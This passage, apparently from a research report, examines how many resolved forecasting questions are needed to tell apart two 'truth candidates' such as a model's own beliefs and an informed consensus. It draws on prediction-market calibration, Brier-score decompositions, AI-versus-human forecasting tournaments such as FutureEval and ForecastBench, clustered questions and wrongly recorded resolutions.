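| Weather, three to six hours before closing | 0.73 | 17% |

A 90% consensus can therefore fail from one time in fifty to one time in six. Le counted trades, so heavily traded contracts influence these figures more than thinly traded ones. Le also estimated that about half of the variation in the slopes is noise. The thesis on Polymarket also found prices too close to 50 cents in every subject, but its overall slope was much milder, at 1.112.

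Errors of this kind complicate comparisons between truth candidates, because a rival can outscore the consensus without containing any new information about the world. A probe that copied the consensus on political questions and pushed every probability further from 50% would outscore it. Before treating a better score as a sign of the model's own knowledge, one would want to correct these errors in the consensus and check whether the rival still scores better.

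### A few questions produce most of the loss

A confident forecaster gets a tiny Brier score when right and a very large one when wrong, so the average can differ a great deal from the score on a typical question. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, reports results for ten forecasters with good records whom Metaculus paid to answer some of the questions in a tournament for AI systems. On 157 questions from July to September 2024, their mean Brier score was 0.157 and their median was 0.0225.

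A score of 0.0225 means assigning 85% probability to what happened, so the experts assigned at least that much on half of the questions. Those 79 questions contributed at most 1.8 to the total loss of 24.7, and the other half contributed at least 93% of it.

This can happen even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose such a forecaster gives 85% to the favoured side of every question. It scores 0.0225 when it is right and 0.7225 when it is wrong. Its median score is 0.0225, the same as the experts', but its mean is 0.1275, and 85% of its loss comes from the 15% of questions it gets wrong. If it were wrong on 40% of the questions, its median would still be 0.0225, so the median doesn't distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one.

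Lu nevertheless compares the experts' median of 0.0225 with a score of 0.135 for o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, and concludes that the experts were far better. The o3 score is a mean over 334 questions. Lu may have mixed them up because the results list the o3 score under "median", but that label refers to taking the median of five forecasts for each question before scoring it.

| | Experts' mean | o3's mean | Standard error of the difference |
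|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (157 questions for the experts, 334 for o3) | 0.157 | 0.135 | 0.021 |
| Later set (41 questions for the experts, 130 for o3) | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.035 |

On average, o3 scored slightly better than the experts on the main set and slightly worse on the later one. Neither difference is much larger than its standard error, calculated here as if o3's scores and the experts' were unrelated, so the published scores don't show that either was better. A paired comparison on the 157 questions that both answered would be a better test.

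### Chance and foreseeable error

The next step is to estimate how much of the consensus's loss was foreseeable. A standard tool for examining a Brier score is the decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It puts questions with the same forecast into a group and compares each group's forecast with its results. Let wₖ be the share of questions in group k, bₖ the forecast for that group, yₖ the share of the group that resolved yes, and y the share of all questions that resolved yes. The average Brier score is then

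y(1 − y) + sum of wₖ(bₖ − yₖ)² − sum of wₖ(yₖ − y)²

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call the three parts of the Brier score uncertainty, calibration and discrimination. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by forecasting the overall rate of yes answers on every question. The calibration part measures miscalibration, so zero is best. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate questions likely to resolve yes from those that aren't.

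Suppose the consensus gives a probability of 0.90 to each of 100 questions, of which 85 resolve yes, and 0.20 to each of another 100, of which 25 resolve yes. Uncertainty is 0.2475, miscalibration is 0.0025 and discrimination is 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.2475 + 0.0025 − 0.09 = 0.16. Miscalibration is foreseeable error in the sense that anyone who knew the record could have replaced 0.90 with 0.85 and 0.20 with 0.25, which would have lowered the score by 0.0025.

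The remaining 0.1575 isn't all chance. Within each group, some questions may have had a much higher true chance than others, and a better-informed rival could have told them apart. What remains after removing miscalibration is

average of q(1 − q) + average variance of q within each group

Only the first part is luck, and the decomposition can't separate it from the second because nobody observes the true chances, q. In the earlier example of a hundred events at 95%, ten of which were really doubtful, Murphy's decomposition gives zero miscalibration and an expected score of 0.0475. A rival forecast that used the true chances would improve on that score by 0.0144, or 30%.

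The decomposition has other limits. Forecasters use many different probabilities, so we have to round their forecasts into groups, and small groups produce miscalibration by chance. With 157 questions in ten equally wide groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would appear miscalibrated by about 0.011. Merkle and Hartman also note that the method suits repeated questions of one kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, because "yes" has no common meaning in a mixed set. If we reworded the second hundred questions above so that yes became no, the forecasts would be just as good and the Brier score would still be 0.16, but discrimination would fall from 0.09 to 0.0025. They propose averaging the decomposition over the different ways of matching up the answers.

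Mixing subjects can also hide miscalibration. Servan-Schreiber reports that the average gap between price and outcome was no more than 2 percentage points on Hypermind, Polymarket and Kalshi. A gap of 2 points on every question would add only 0.0004 to the Brier score. But Le found that Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents resolved yes about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time for weather. Pooling the two subjects partly cancels these errors. Correcting the price of those political contracts would have removed about 15% of their expected loss.

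Foreseeable error in a consensus forecast can be found by comparing it with the forecasts of people who did better. On ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, the superforecasters' average score was about a fifth lower than the public's, so at least that share of the public's loss was foreseeable.

Small markets can leave about as much room for improvement. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares forecasts of the 2024 US elections. On presidential contracts for individual states and districts, Polymarket scored 0.040 and Kalshi 0.041, both better than FiveThirtyEight's statistical model, which scored 0.053. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened markets on 24 races for the House of Representatives, which attracted only $236,000 in total. Kalshi scored 0.241 on these races, hardly better than giving everything 50%. FiveThirtyEight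 scored 0.192 and did better in 20 of the 24. Its lead was again about a fifth of Kalshi's score, though one election night is a small sample.

A rival forecaster would probably find less to correct in a busy market. *Foresight Arena* argues from Murphy's decomposition that a rival's edge over an almost perfectly calibrated market equals its extra discrimination minus its own miscalibration. The paper puts the likely edge at 0.01 to 0.03, which is an informed guess rather than a measurement. For a market with a Brier score between 0.12 and 0.165, that edge would be 6 to 25% of the loss.

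### Questions about science and AI

Expert consensus may fail more often on scientific questions, which may have no similar past cases to guide forecasts. Metaculus forecasts about AI give some support for this. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* found an average Brier score of 0.210 on AI questions, compared with 0.127 on all questions. If the AI forecasts were calibrated, the favoured side would have lost at least 30% of the time. The AI forecasts were still better than forecasts based on past rates of yes answers, which scored about 0.25.

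Lu's ten experts also had their worst median score, 0.1625, on science and technology, compared with 0.0169 on politics, but there were fewer than 20 science questions. In the market figures that Servan-Schreiber cites, Polymarket did better on science, technology and health (0.103) than on elections and geopolitics (0.163), while Kalshi did worse (0.192 versus 0.161). Those science samples were also small, at roughly 30 to 40 markets each.

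Unpublished experimental results could be particularly useful for telling truth candidates apart, because researchers can ask many separate questions about them without waiting for an event to happen. Researchers have already run prediction markets on whether published findings would replicate. If, for illustration, experts were wrong about a third of some set of results, and a third of those errors were foreseeable, f would be about 11%. A high error rate alone wouldn't be enough. An experiment is useful if the existing evidence points to its result and people have failed to put that evidence together.

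### How many resolved questions there are

Resolved questions in the ordinary sense are plentiful. Li and colleagues drew their sample from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Le's data include 210,608 Kalshi contracts from July 2021 to the end of 2025, nearly all of them resolved. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) mentions two smaller sets, one of over 5,000 questions from five forecasting sites and another of about 38,000 from Polymarket.

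The number of useful questions is much smaller. Only 6,609 of the Kalshi contracts were about politics, while 76,181 were about cryptocurrency prices and 55,637 were about sports. Many contracts also concern the same event, with an average of 3.7 per event on the closing day in the data of Bürgi and colleagues. Prediction markets now handle billions of dollars a month, according to a long-standing supporter in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026). More betting doesn't necessarily mean more useful questions, because sports account for 75 to 90% of Kalshi's volume by some estimates. For any particular model, only questions that resolve after its training data ends can provide a clean test.

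Language models can now write new questions in large numbers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models with web access to turn 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Other copies of the models checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an automatic system could resolve it. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine.

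The questions were written between 27 September and 2 October 2025. They were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of the year, and the automatic system determined the answers in January 2026. Of the 1,499 questions, 29% resolved yes. Based on a manual check of 100 questions, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% should have been cancelled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the system resolved about 5% wrongly. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 questions accepted about three quarters, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or flawed.

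So a small team could obtain well over a thousand resolved questions in about four months. Checking all 1,499 answers by hand, at the measured average of 13 minutes each, would take about 325 hours, which is longer than it took to write the questions.

New questions have no market price or crowd forecast. But comparing two probes requires human forecasts for only a small sample of questions, to confirm which probe follows informed opinion.

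### An estimate of the disagreement rate

The calculation below gives a disagreement rate of about 3%. It treats both candidates as answering only yes or no.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the consensus is wrong | 10% | Assumption, close to the Polymarket figure a month ahead and the estimate for Kalshi |
| Share of those errors that were foreseeable | One third | Assumption, with no direct measurement behind it |
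| Share of foreseeable errors that the model avoids | All | Best case |
| Questions on which the rival departs from a correct consensus | None | Best case |
| Disagreement rate f | 3.3% | 10% × 1/3 |

The assumed 10% is probably too low for contested questions weeks or months ahead, where the records suggest 15% or more, and it is too high for well-covered elections. The assumed one third looks somewhat high. Comparisons between human forecasters suggest about a fifth, but those are fractions of the Brier loss, not of wrong answers, and they count only what one rival foresaw. A model could foresee more if it knew much more than people do. Changing these two assumptions moves f by a factor of ten.

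| Consensus wrong on | A tenth foreseeable | A fifth foreseeable | A third foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of questions | 0.5% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 10% of questions | 1% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 16% of questions | 1.6% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The best-case assumptions matter even more. A model that foresees an error usually has good reason to doubt the consensus but doesn't know the answer. Suppose it correctly sees that the consensus answer has only a 30% chance of being right on certain questions. If it disagrees on those questions, it will be right 70% of the time. To avoid the same 3.3% of errors, it has to disagree on about 4.8% of all questions, and on 1.4% it will be wrong where the consensus was right. More frequent disagreements reduce the number of questions needed, but a model that is right in 70% of its disagreements needs 37 of them for a reliable result, compared with five for a model that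 is always right. The total number of questions needed rises from about 150 to nearly 800.

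## What live comparisons of nearly equal forecasters have shown

Several organisations already compare forecasters of similar skill, mostly to find out whether AI systems can match the best people. The same statistics apply to comparing two features inside one model, so the results give a realistic idea of what 50, 100 or 1,000 questions can settle. Telling truth candidates apart may be harder than these results suggest, because separate forecasters use different information and methods.

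### Professionals against bots

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, professional forecasters compete with bots built on language models. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament. The bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals with strong records on Metaculus forecast 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals didn't answer and put the best ten in a team, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot get into the team. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bots couldn't see the professionals' probabilities.

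The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. This is the paired difference in log score on a different scale, with 69 points to a bit. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
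| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would therefore appear 93.5% of the time. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row.

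The professionals won three of the first four tournaments by a statistically significant margin. In the second quarter of 2025, their total lead over 93 questions was 27 bits, which means odds of more than 100 million to 1 if one of the two teams had exactly the right probabilities. In spring 2026, the lead was 1.8 bits, or about 3.4 to 1. If the summer tournament also had around 100 shared questions, the total lead was about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 to 1.

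The bots' improvement is well established. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, their average score rose by 18.8 points, four times the standard error of the change. The further rise of one point by summer could easily be luck.

Individual questions also became less informative as the teams' forecasts converged. The standard deviation of the score on one question fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. A difference of 18 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.2:1.

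### How many questions the last gap would need

For the usual one-sided test, the number of questions needed is 6.18 times the square of the standard deviation divided by the square of the gap.

| Tournament | Gap (points) | Standard deviation on one question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 42 | 27 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 18 | 1,300 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 32, if there were 100 questions | 93,000 |

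Even with the smaller spread from the spring, detecting a gap of 0.26 points would take about 30,000 questions. At three tournaments a year with 100 shared questions each, reaching that number would take about 100 years, and reaching the larger figure would take about 310.

The true gap may not be 0.26 points, though. It could be several points in either direction, and a much smaller test would detect a gap that large. When one forecaster has the right probabilities and the differences are small, its expected lead on one question, in natural log units, is half the variance of that lead. For the spring teams this is about 1.6 points. If one team had been exactly right, it would have taken roughly 190 questions to choose between the two and 750 to show that the right one was better. The tournament had 99 questions, and its confidence interval includes a lead of 1.6 points for either team.

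Counting the questions on which each forecaster scored better can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.90, and one forecaster gives it 0.90 while another gives it 0.95. The second scores better whenever the event happens, which is 90% of the time, but it averages 2.1 points lower because it loses by much more when the event doesn't happen. In the spring tournament, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions. A fair coin would give either side a majority that large less than 1% of the time, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the professionals' wins.

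### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench uses many more questions, but its comparison is harder. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, publishes 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of riots. One asked whether a swimmer would still hold a particular world record a month later.

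The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered different ones. Comparing ordinary Brier scores would favor whoever had the easier set. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe an adjustment for difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score. For dataset questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. According to Dominus, the institute tested the method on simulated forecasters and found a rank correlation of 0.91 with their true skill, compared with 0.64 for the unadjusted Brier score.

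In autumn 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The two had answered none of the same questions, so Bastani and colleagues had to extrapolate the comparison from other models that shared questions with each. They projected that language models would catch up in late 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values from the test against equal accuracy were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

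The institute cautioned that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results fit parity better than outperformance, and that an extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which will allow a paired comparison if they and the AI systems answer the same questions.

### Not distinguished and equal

A high p-value means the data don't rule out equality, but they may not rule out a large difference either. A test with too few questions will usually give a high p-value even if the forecasters differ.

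Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions on ForecastBench had resolved by August 2026. On these, their average Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, according to Dominus, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's system was 0.0220 better than the market on its own questions, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The two leads differ by 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012. These results are compatible with Cassi's system being anywhere from 0.020 worse than the superforecasters to 0.029 better. A deficit of 0.020 is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025, when the institute was still reporting that superforecasters outperformed every model. The dataset questions add evidence about overall accuracy, but not about accuracy on market questions.

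Showing that two forecasters are equally good requires deciding how large a difference would matter, then collecting enough questions to rule out anything larger. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. The usual method, two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen margin. For FutureEval's spring tournament, that interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 points, which would support a claim that the teams were within five points of each other, but not within two.

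If the teams were equal, showing with 80% power that they were within two points of each other would take about 700 questions at the spring tournament's noise level and 2,200 at the summer's estimated level. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers, and no finite number of questions can show that the difference is exactly zero.

Summaries of the results can easily lose this distinction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, states that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", and cites ForecastBench and another competition, the Metaculus Cup. The claim may be true, but a failure to detect a difference doesn't establish it.

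### One tournament win

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. The Cup is a seasonal competition open to people and AI systems, with hundreds of entrants. AI systems also took second and fifth place, and humans took third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the spring Cup, humans came first and second, and an AI system came third.

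The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which treats the spring placings as a statistical dead heat because luck plays such a large part. In FutureEval's spring tournament, which had nearly 300 questions, the ten best bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, and a typical confidence interval was 8.5 points wide. With fifty questions, the intervals would be about 21 points wide, nearly four times the gap between first and tenth place, so the order of forecasters this close would be mostly luck. The figures won't be exactly the same for the Cup, because it scores forecasts over a question's whole lifetime.

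The winner of a large contest is also likely to have been luckier than most entrants. If ten people and ten AI systems were all equally good, an AI system would win half the time, and one group would always take at least three of the first five places. The September split was three to two, the most even possible. Still, a win by an AI system means more than it would have a year or two earlier, because a system has to be close to the best people to have much chance of winning.

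In the summer FutureEval tournament, four of the ten professionals scored better than every individual bot. The Cup's ranking was different, but the tournaments had different entrants and questions, and neither ranking is precise enough to make the difference surprising. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares recent tournament placings to exhibition results. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, doesn't think the placings prove that AI systems equal human forecasters, but he does think AI forecasters have become hard to dismiss.

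Betting profits also rank forecasters. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. If all of it came from reinvesting the original stake, the money grew by a factor of 55,000, which a gambler betting at fair prices has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of achieving. That would be nearly 16 bits of evidence against the market's probabilities if the developer had been picked in advance, but people hear about this return because it was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Among a million gamblers, up to 18 could be expected to do as well by luck. The profit may also have come from reacting to news faster than other traders, which is a different skill from forecasting better.

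### Forecasts that stay close to the market

A forecaster can do well on market questions by repeating the market price. When GPT-4.5 took part in ForecastBench, its prompt included the current price, and its answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Bastani and colleagues found that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and that its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point.

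Most of those questions could contribute almost nothing to a comparison with the market. If GPT-4.5's probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.35, a correlation of 0.994 implies a root mean square gap of almost 4 percentage points. The median gap was only half a point, so a minority of larger gaps must account for the difference. The half of the questions with the smallest gaps would contribute less than 1% of the total squared gap. If two truth candidates differ in the same way, the total number of questions will be a poor measure of how much evidence a test contains.

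Good Judgment, which sells forecasts, objected to the parity claim in *Not So Fast*, saying that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or merely aggregate market prices. It also objected to the choice of questions. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate data can largely answer.

Dominus then compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market, using 423,396 resolved forecasts. A bootstrap estimated how much each entry's average difference from the market would vary with a different set of questions. For each entry, the bootstrap sampled at random from that entry's own questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the average difference. Repeating this 2,000 times gave a range of plausible values. Sampling whole questions kept each forecast with its market price and outcome, so the comparison stayed paired.

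Of the 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market after a correction for the number of tests, and none scored significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better than the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference group since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention by topping the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions.

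The figure of 442 also comes with a caveat. Dominus describes these entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the market price on the day forecasts were due, and the price in the prompt was ten days older. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the older price exactly would trail the newer one by 0.0076 on average, and with enough questions it would count as significantly worse than the market. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries score no better than the newer price, but only 204 score no better than the older one.

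Dominus also reports that ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of their accuracy came from the consensus, and departing from it made their forecasts worse on average. A feature could likewise look accurate because it represents informed opinion well, even if it is usually wrong when it differs from that opinion.

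A forecaster that scores worse than the market may still have information the market lacks. *AIA Forecaster*, which also uses a question-level bootstrap, describes a system that did worse than the market consensus on a set of heavily traded markets, but improved on the consensus when combined with it. We would expect this if the truth lay between the two forecasts but closer to the market's. Suppose the truth is 30% of the way from the market's probability to the system's on every question, and D is the mean squared gap between the two. The market then beats the system by 0.4D, but a mixture with 30% weight on the system beats the market by 0.09D. Testing such a mixture on new questions could show that a truth candidate contains information the consensus lacks, even if the candidate loses the direct comparison. The mixture's advantage is small, so detecting it takes about 11 times as many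 questions as detecting the system's advantage would if the system were exactly right.

### Small differences between models

Paired comparisons of language models are mostly inconclusive even with more than 1,000 questions. Li and colleagues asked six models about resolved Polymarket questions, giving them only the question and no news. They compared the models in pairs on the questions both had answered and used a bootstrap to check each difference.

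| Comparison | Change in Brier score | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | +0.004 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.6 | +0.009 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters to 32 billion | −0.024 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 | +0.004 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.1 | −0.003 | No |

A negative number means the second model was better, so the larger Qwen model improved on the smaller one and the newer Opus did slightly worse than the older one. The scores cover questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, about 1,500 for most models.

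Li and colleagues conclude that larger or newer models forecast better only up to a certain level of ability. The three statistically insignificant results give this weak support. The two Sonnet models shared at most 1,152 questions, and a difference of 0.004 was too small to be significant. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take at least 1,800 questions. If one candidate were calibrated given both forecasts, even a lead of 0.004 would correspond to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points between the forecasts.

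According to the paper, the newer Sonnet's training data also ran until January 2026, so it may already have contained some of the answers. That would normally help the newer model, so it is more surprising that it did no better, but it also means the comparison doesn't measure forecasting skill alone.

### Shared mistakes

A model's own view can beat the consensus only if it avoids some of the consensus's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives weak evidence that models may not do this. Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and calculated each model's error, p − x. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models behave like one oracle with some noise added.

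Part of that correlation is shared luck. If two forecasters both give the true chance on every question, their errors are identical, although neither has made a mistake. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, while the models averaged 0.175. If the crowd's whole score came from unavoidable chance, two models with unrelated mistakes would still have an error correlation of about 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.77 would then mean that the models' mistakes had a correlation of about 0.5, which is considerable overlap but far from identical mistakes.

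Spiro also tested whether language models had influenced human forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but movement towards the eventual outcomes could explain this. The remaining effect was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.025, and the test had 23% power to detect an effect of that size. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but by the usual calculation that would raise the power to about 46%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,300.

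Spiro calculated how far the models and the crowd each overestimated the chance of a yes in each of five subjects. Across subjects, the two sets of overestimates had a correlation of 0.87 on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 on later ones. Spiro takes the first figure as a sign that models inherited human biases from their training data. If they did, a model's own view would repeat many of the consensus's errors, and fewer of the resolved questions would help tell the two candidates apart.

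But each correlation rests on only five points. The standard 95% intervals are about −0.04 to 0.99 for the first and −0.93 to 0.80 for the second, so the data don't show that the two periods differ. Averages by subject also can't show whether a model and the crowd were wrong about the same events. A better test would take the questions on which the crowd was confident, including those it got right, and check how often a model's departures from the crowd were in the right direction.

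## Dependent questions, wrong resolutions and answers known in advance

The counts so far assume that the questions are independent, that the recorded answers are correct, and that neither candidate had seen those answers before giving its probabilities. Real sets of questions often break all three assumptions. Dependence mostly increases the number of questions needed, while wrong or leaked answers can also make the worse candidate win.

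### One event can settle many questions

Suppose twenty questions depend on whether the ceasefire lasts, such as whether aid convoys keep crossing the border and whether the airport reopens. In the extreme case they all have the same answer, and the candidates give each question 0.60 and 0.75, as before. If the answer is yes, adding up the evidence from all twenty gives 6.4 bits in favor of the model-belief candidate, or odds of 87:1. But the twenty answers amount to only one independent piece of evidence, so the correct odds are still 1.25:1.

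Usually the dependence is only partial. Let r be the correlation between the score differences on two questions about the same event. If n questions come in clusters of m, the effective number of questions (the number of independent questions that would carry as much evidence) is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The denominator comes from the variance of a cluster's total. Each question adds its own variance plus r times that amount for each of the other m − 1 questions in its cluster. With m = 20 and r = 0.5, 1,000 questions count as about 95 independent questions.

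More questions about the same events hardly help. Those 1,000 questions cover 50 events.

| Questions per event | Total for 50 events | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 83 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 98 |

The questions about these events never count as more than 100 independent ones, however many one asks. Another 50 events with five questions each would add 83.

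The correlation r depends on the candidates as well as the events. Suppose twenty questions ask whether a party will win each of twenty similar districts, and the results have a correlation of 0.5. If the model-belief candidate is 5 points above the consensus in every district, a national swing helps or hurts it everywhere, and r is 0.5. If it is 5 points above in ten districts and 5 points below in the other ten, the effects of the swing cancel out, and a thousand questions split this way would count as about 2,000 independent ones.

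Clusters are common in practice. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) started from 7,913 Polymarket questions about only 1,916 events, or about four questions per event. With r = 0.5 and equal clusters, they would count as about 3,100 independent questions. Unequal clusters reduce the count further, because the largest ones contain most of the repetition. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated from news, 121 were about diplomacy in the Gaza war. Even with r = 0.1, those 121 would count as nine independent questions. A language model compared random pairs of questions on the same topic and rated only 2% of them quite similar, but two questions can be about different things and still depend on the same peace agreement.

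A benchmark's design can also make its questions dependent. In its original format, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked each dataset question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Half of the 1,000 questions for language models combined two others from the set and asked about every combination of answers. A single pair of dataset questions therefore produced 32 forecasts, four combinations of answers for each of eight dates.

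### Standard errors that allow for clusters

We don't have to guess r, because the resolved questions show how strongly the score differences cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for the standard error of a paired comparison. First subtract the average score difference from each question's difference, to get a deviation. Then add up the deviations within each event, so that

standard error = √(sum over events of (event's total deviation)²) / n

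If the questions within an event are independent, their deviations tend to cancel before the squaring. If they depend on each other, the deviations add up and the standard error grows.

Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the number of questions needed. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one, so the test needed about nine times as many questions to reach the same precision as with independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 questions gave the precision of about 700 independent ones. These figures are for single scores, but paired differences can cluster just as badly. For one pair of models, Kotawala found that allowing for clustering by subject raised the required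 number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

The formula needs many events. With only one, the deviations sum to exactly zero, so the standard error is also zero, even though the real uncertainty is greatest then. A bootstrap that samples whole events rather than questions has the same limitation. Researchers should also group the questions before they know the answers, since otherwise they could try several groupings and keep the one that gives a significant result.

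### Betting on an election

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of forecasts that depend on one event. Someone forecasting American politics in September 2024 might have faced many questions about 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners, while one that assumed a particular winner would have done very well if right and very badly if wrong.

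Their mathematical version uses coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether all later flips land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. The honest forecast of heads is 1/2 for every flip, but a gambler forecasts 2/3. Compared with the honest forecaster, the gambler gains an average of 0.08 bits per flip if the later flips favour heads and loses 0.25 if they favour tails.

After 100 flips, the gambler is ahead by at least 8:1 more than 40% of the time, although the honest forecaster has the right probability for every flip. With independent questions, the chance of such a lead would be at most 1/8. Even a correlation of 1/9 between flips makes 100 flips count as about eight independent ones, and no number of flips can count as more than nine.

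Paleka and colleagues think it unclear whether today's language models gamble in this way, because the models' answers aren't very consistent with each other. But a single event can distort a truth candidate's score even without gambling. If a model happened to be sure who would win the election, its probabilities on dozens of later questions would reflect that, and the election result would make the candidate look very good or very bad. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods. Both the forecasting date and the resolution dates have to change between periods, so that any one election is still undecided in only one of them.

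### When the recorded answer is wrong

When both candidates answer only yes or no, a wrong resolution affects the comparison only if they disagree, because otherwise it changes both scores equally. In a disagreement, it gives the win to the candidate that answered incorrectly. Random errors therefore bring the better candidate's share of wins closer to half. With 5% of resolutions wrong, a rival that wins 70% of disagreements appears to win 68%, and the test needs about 46 disagreements instead of 37. A rival that is never wrong needs eight disagreements instead of five, because it has only a 77% chance of being scored the winner in all five.

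The damage can be much greater when the candidates give probabilities and differ only in confidence. Suppose the consensus candidate gives 0.97 and the model-belief candidate 0.999. The model-belief candidate gains 0.0425 bits on the consensus candidate from each correctly recorded yes, and loses 4.9 bits when a yes is recorded as a no. One wrong resolution cancels about 115 right ones, or about 64 under the Brier score.

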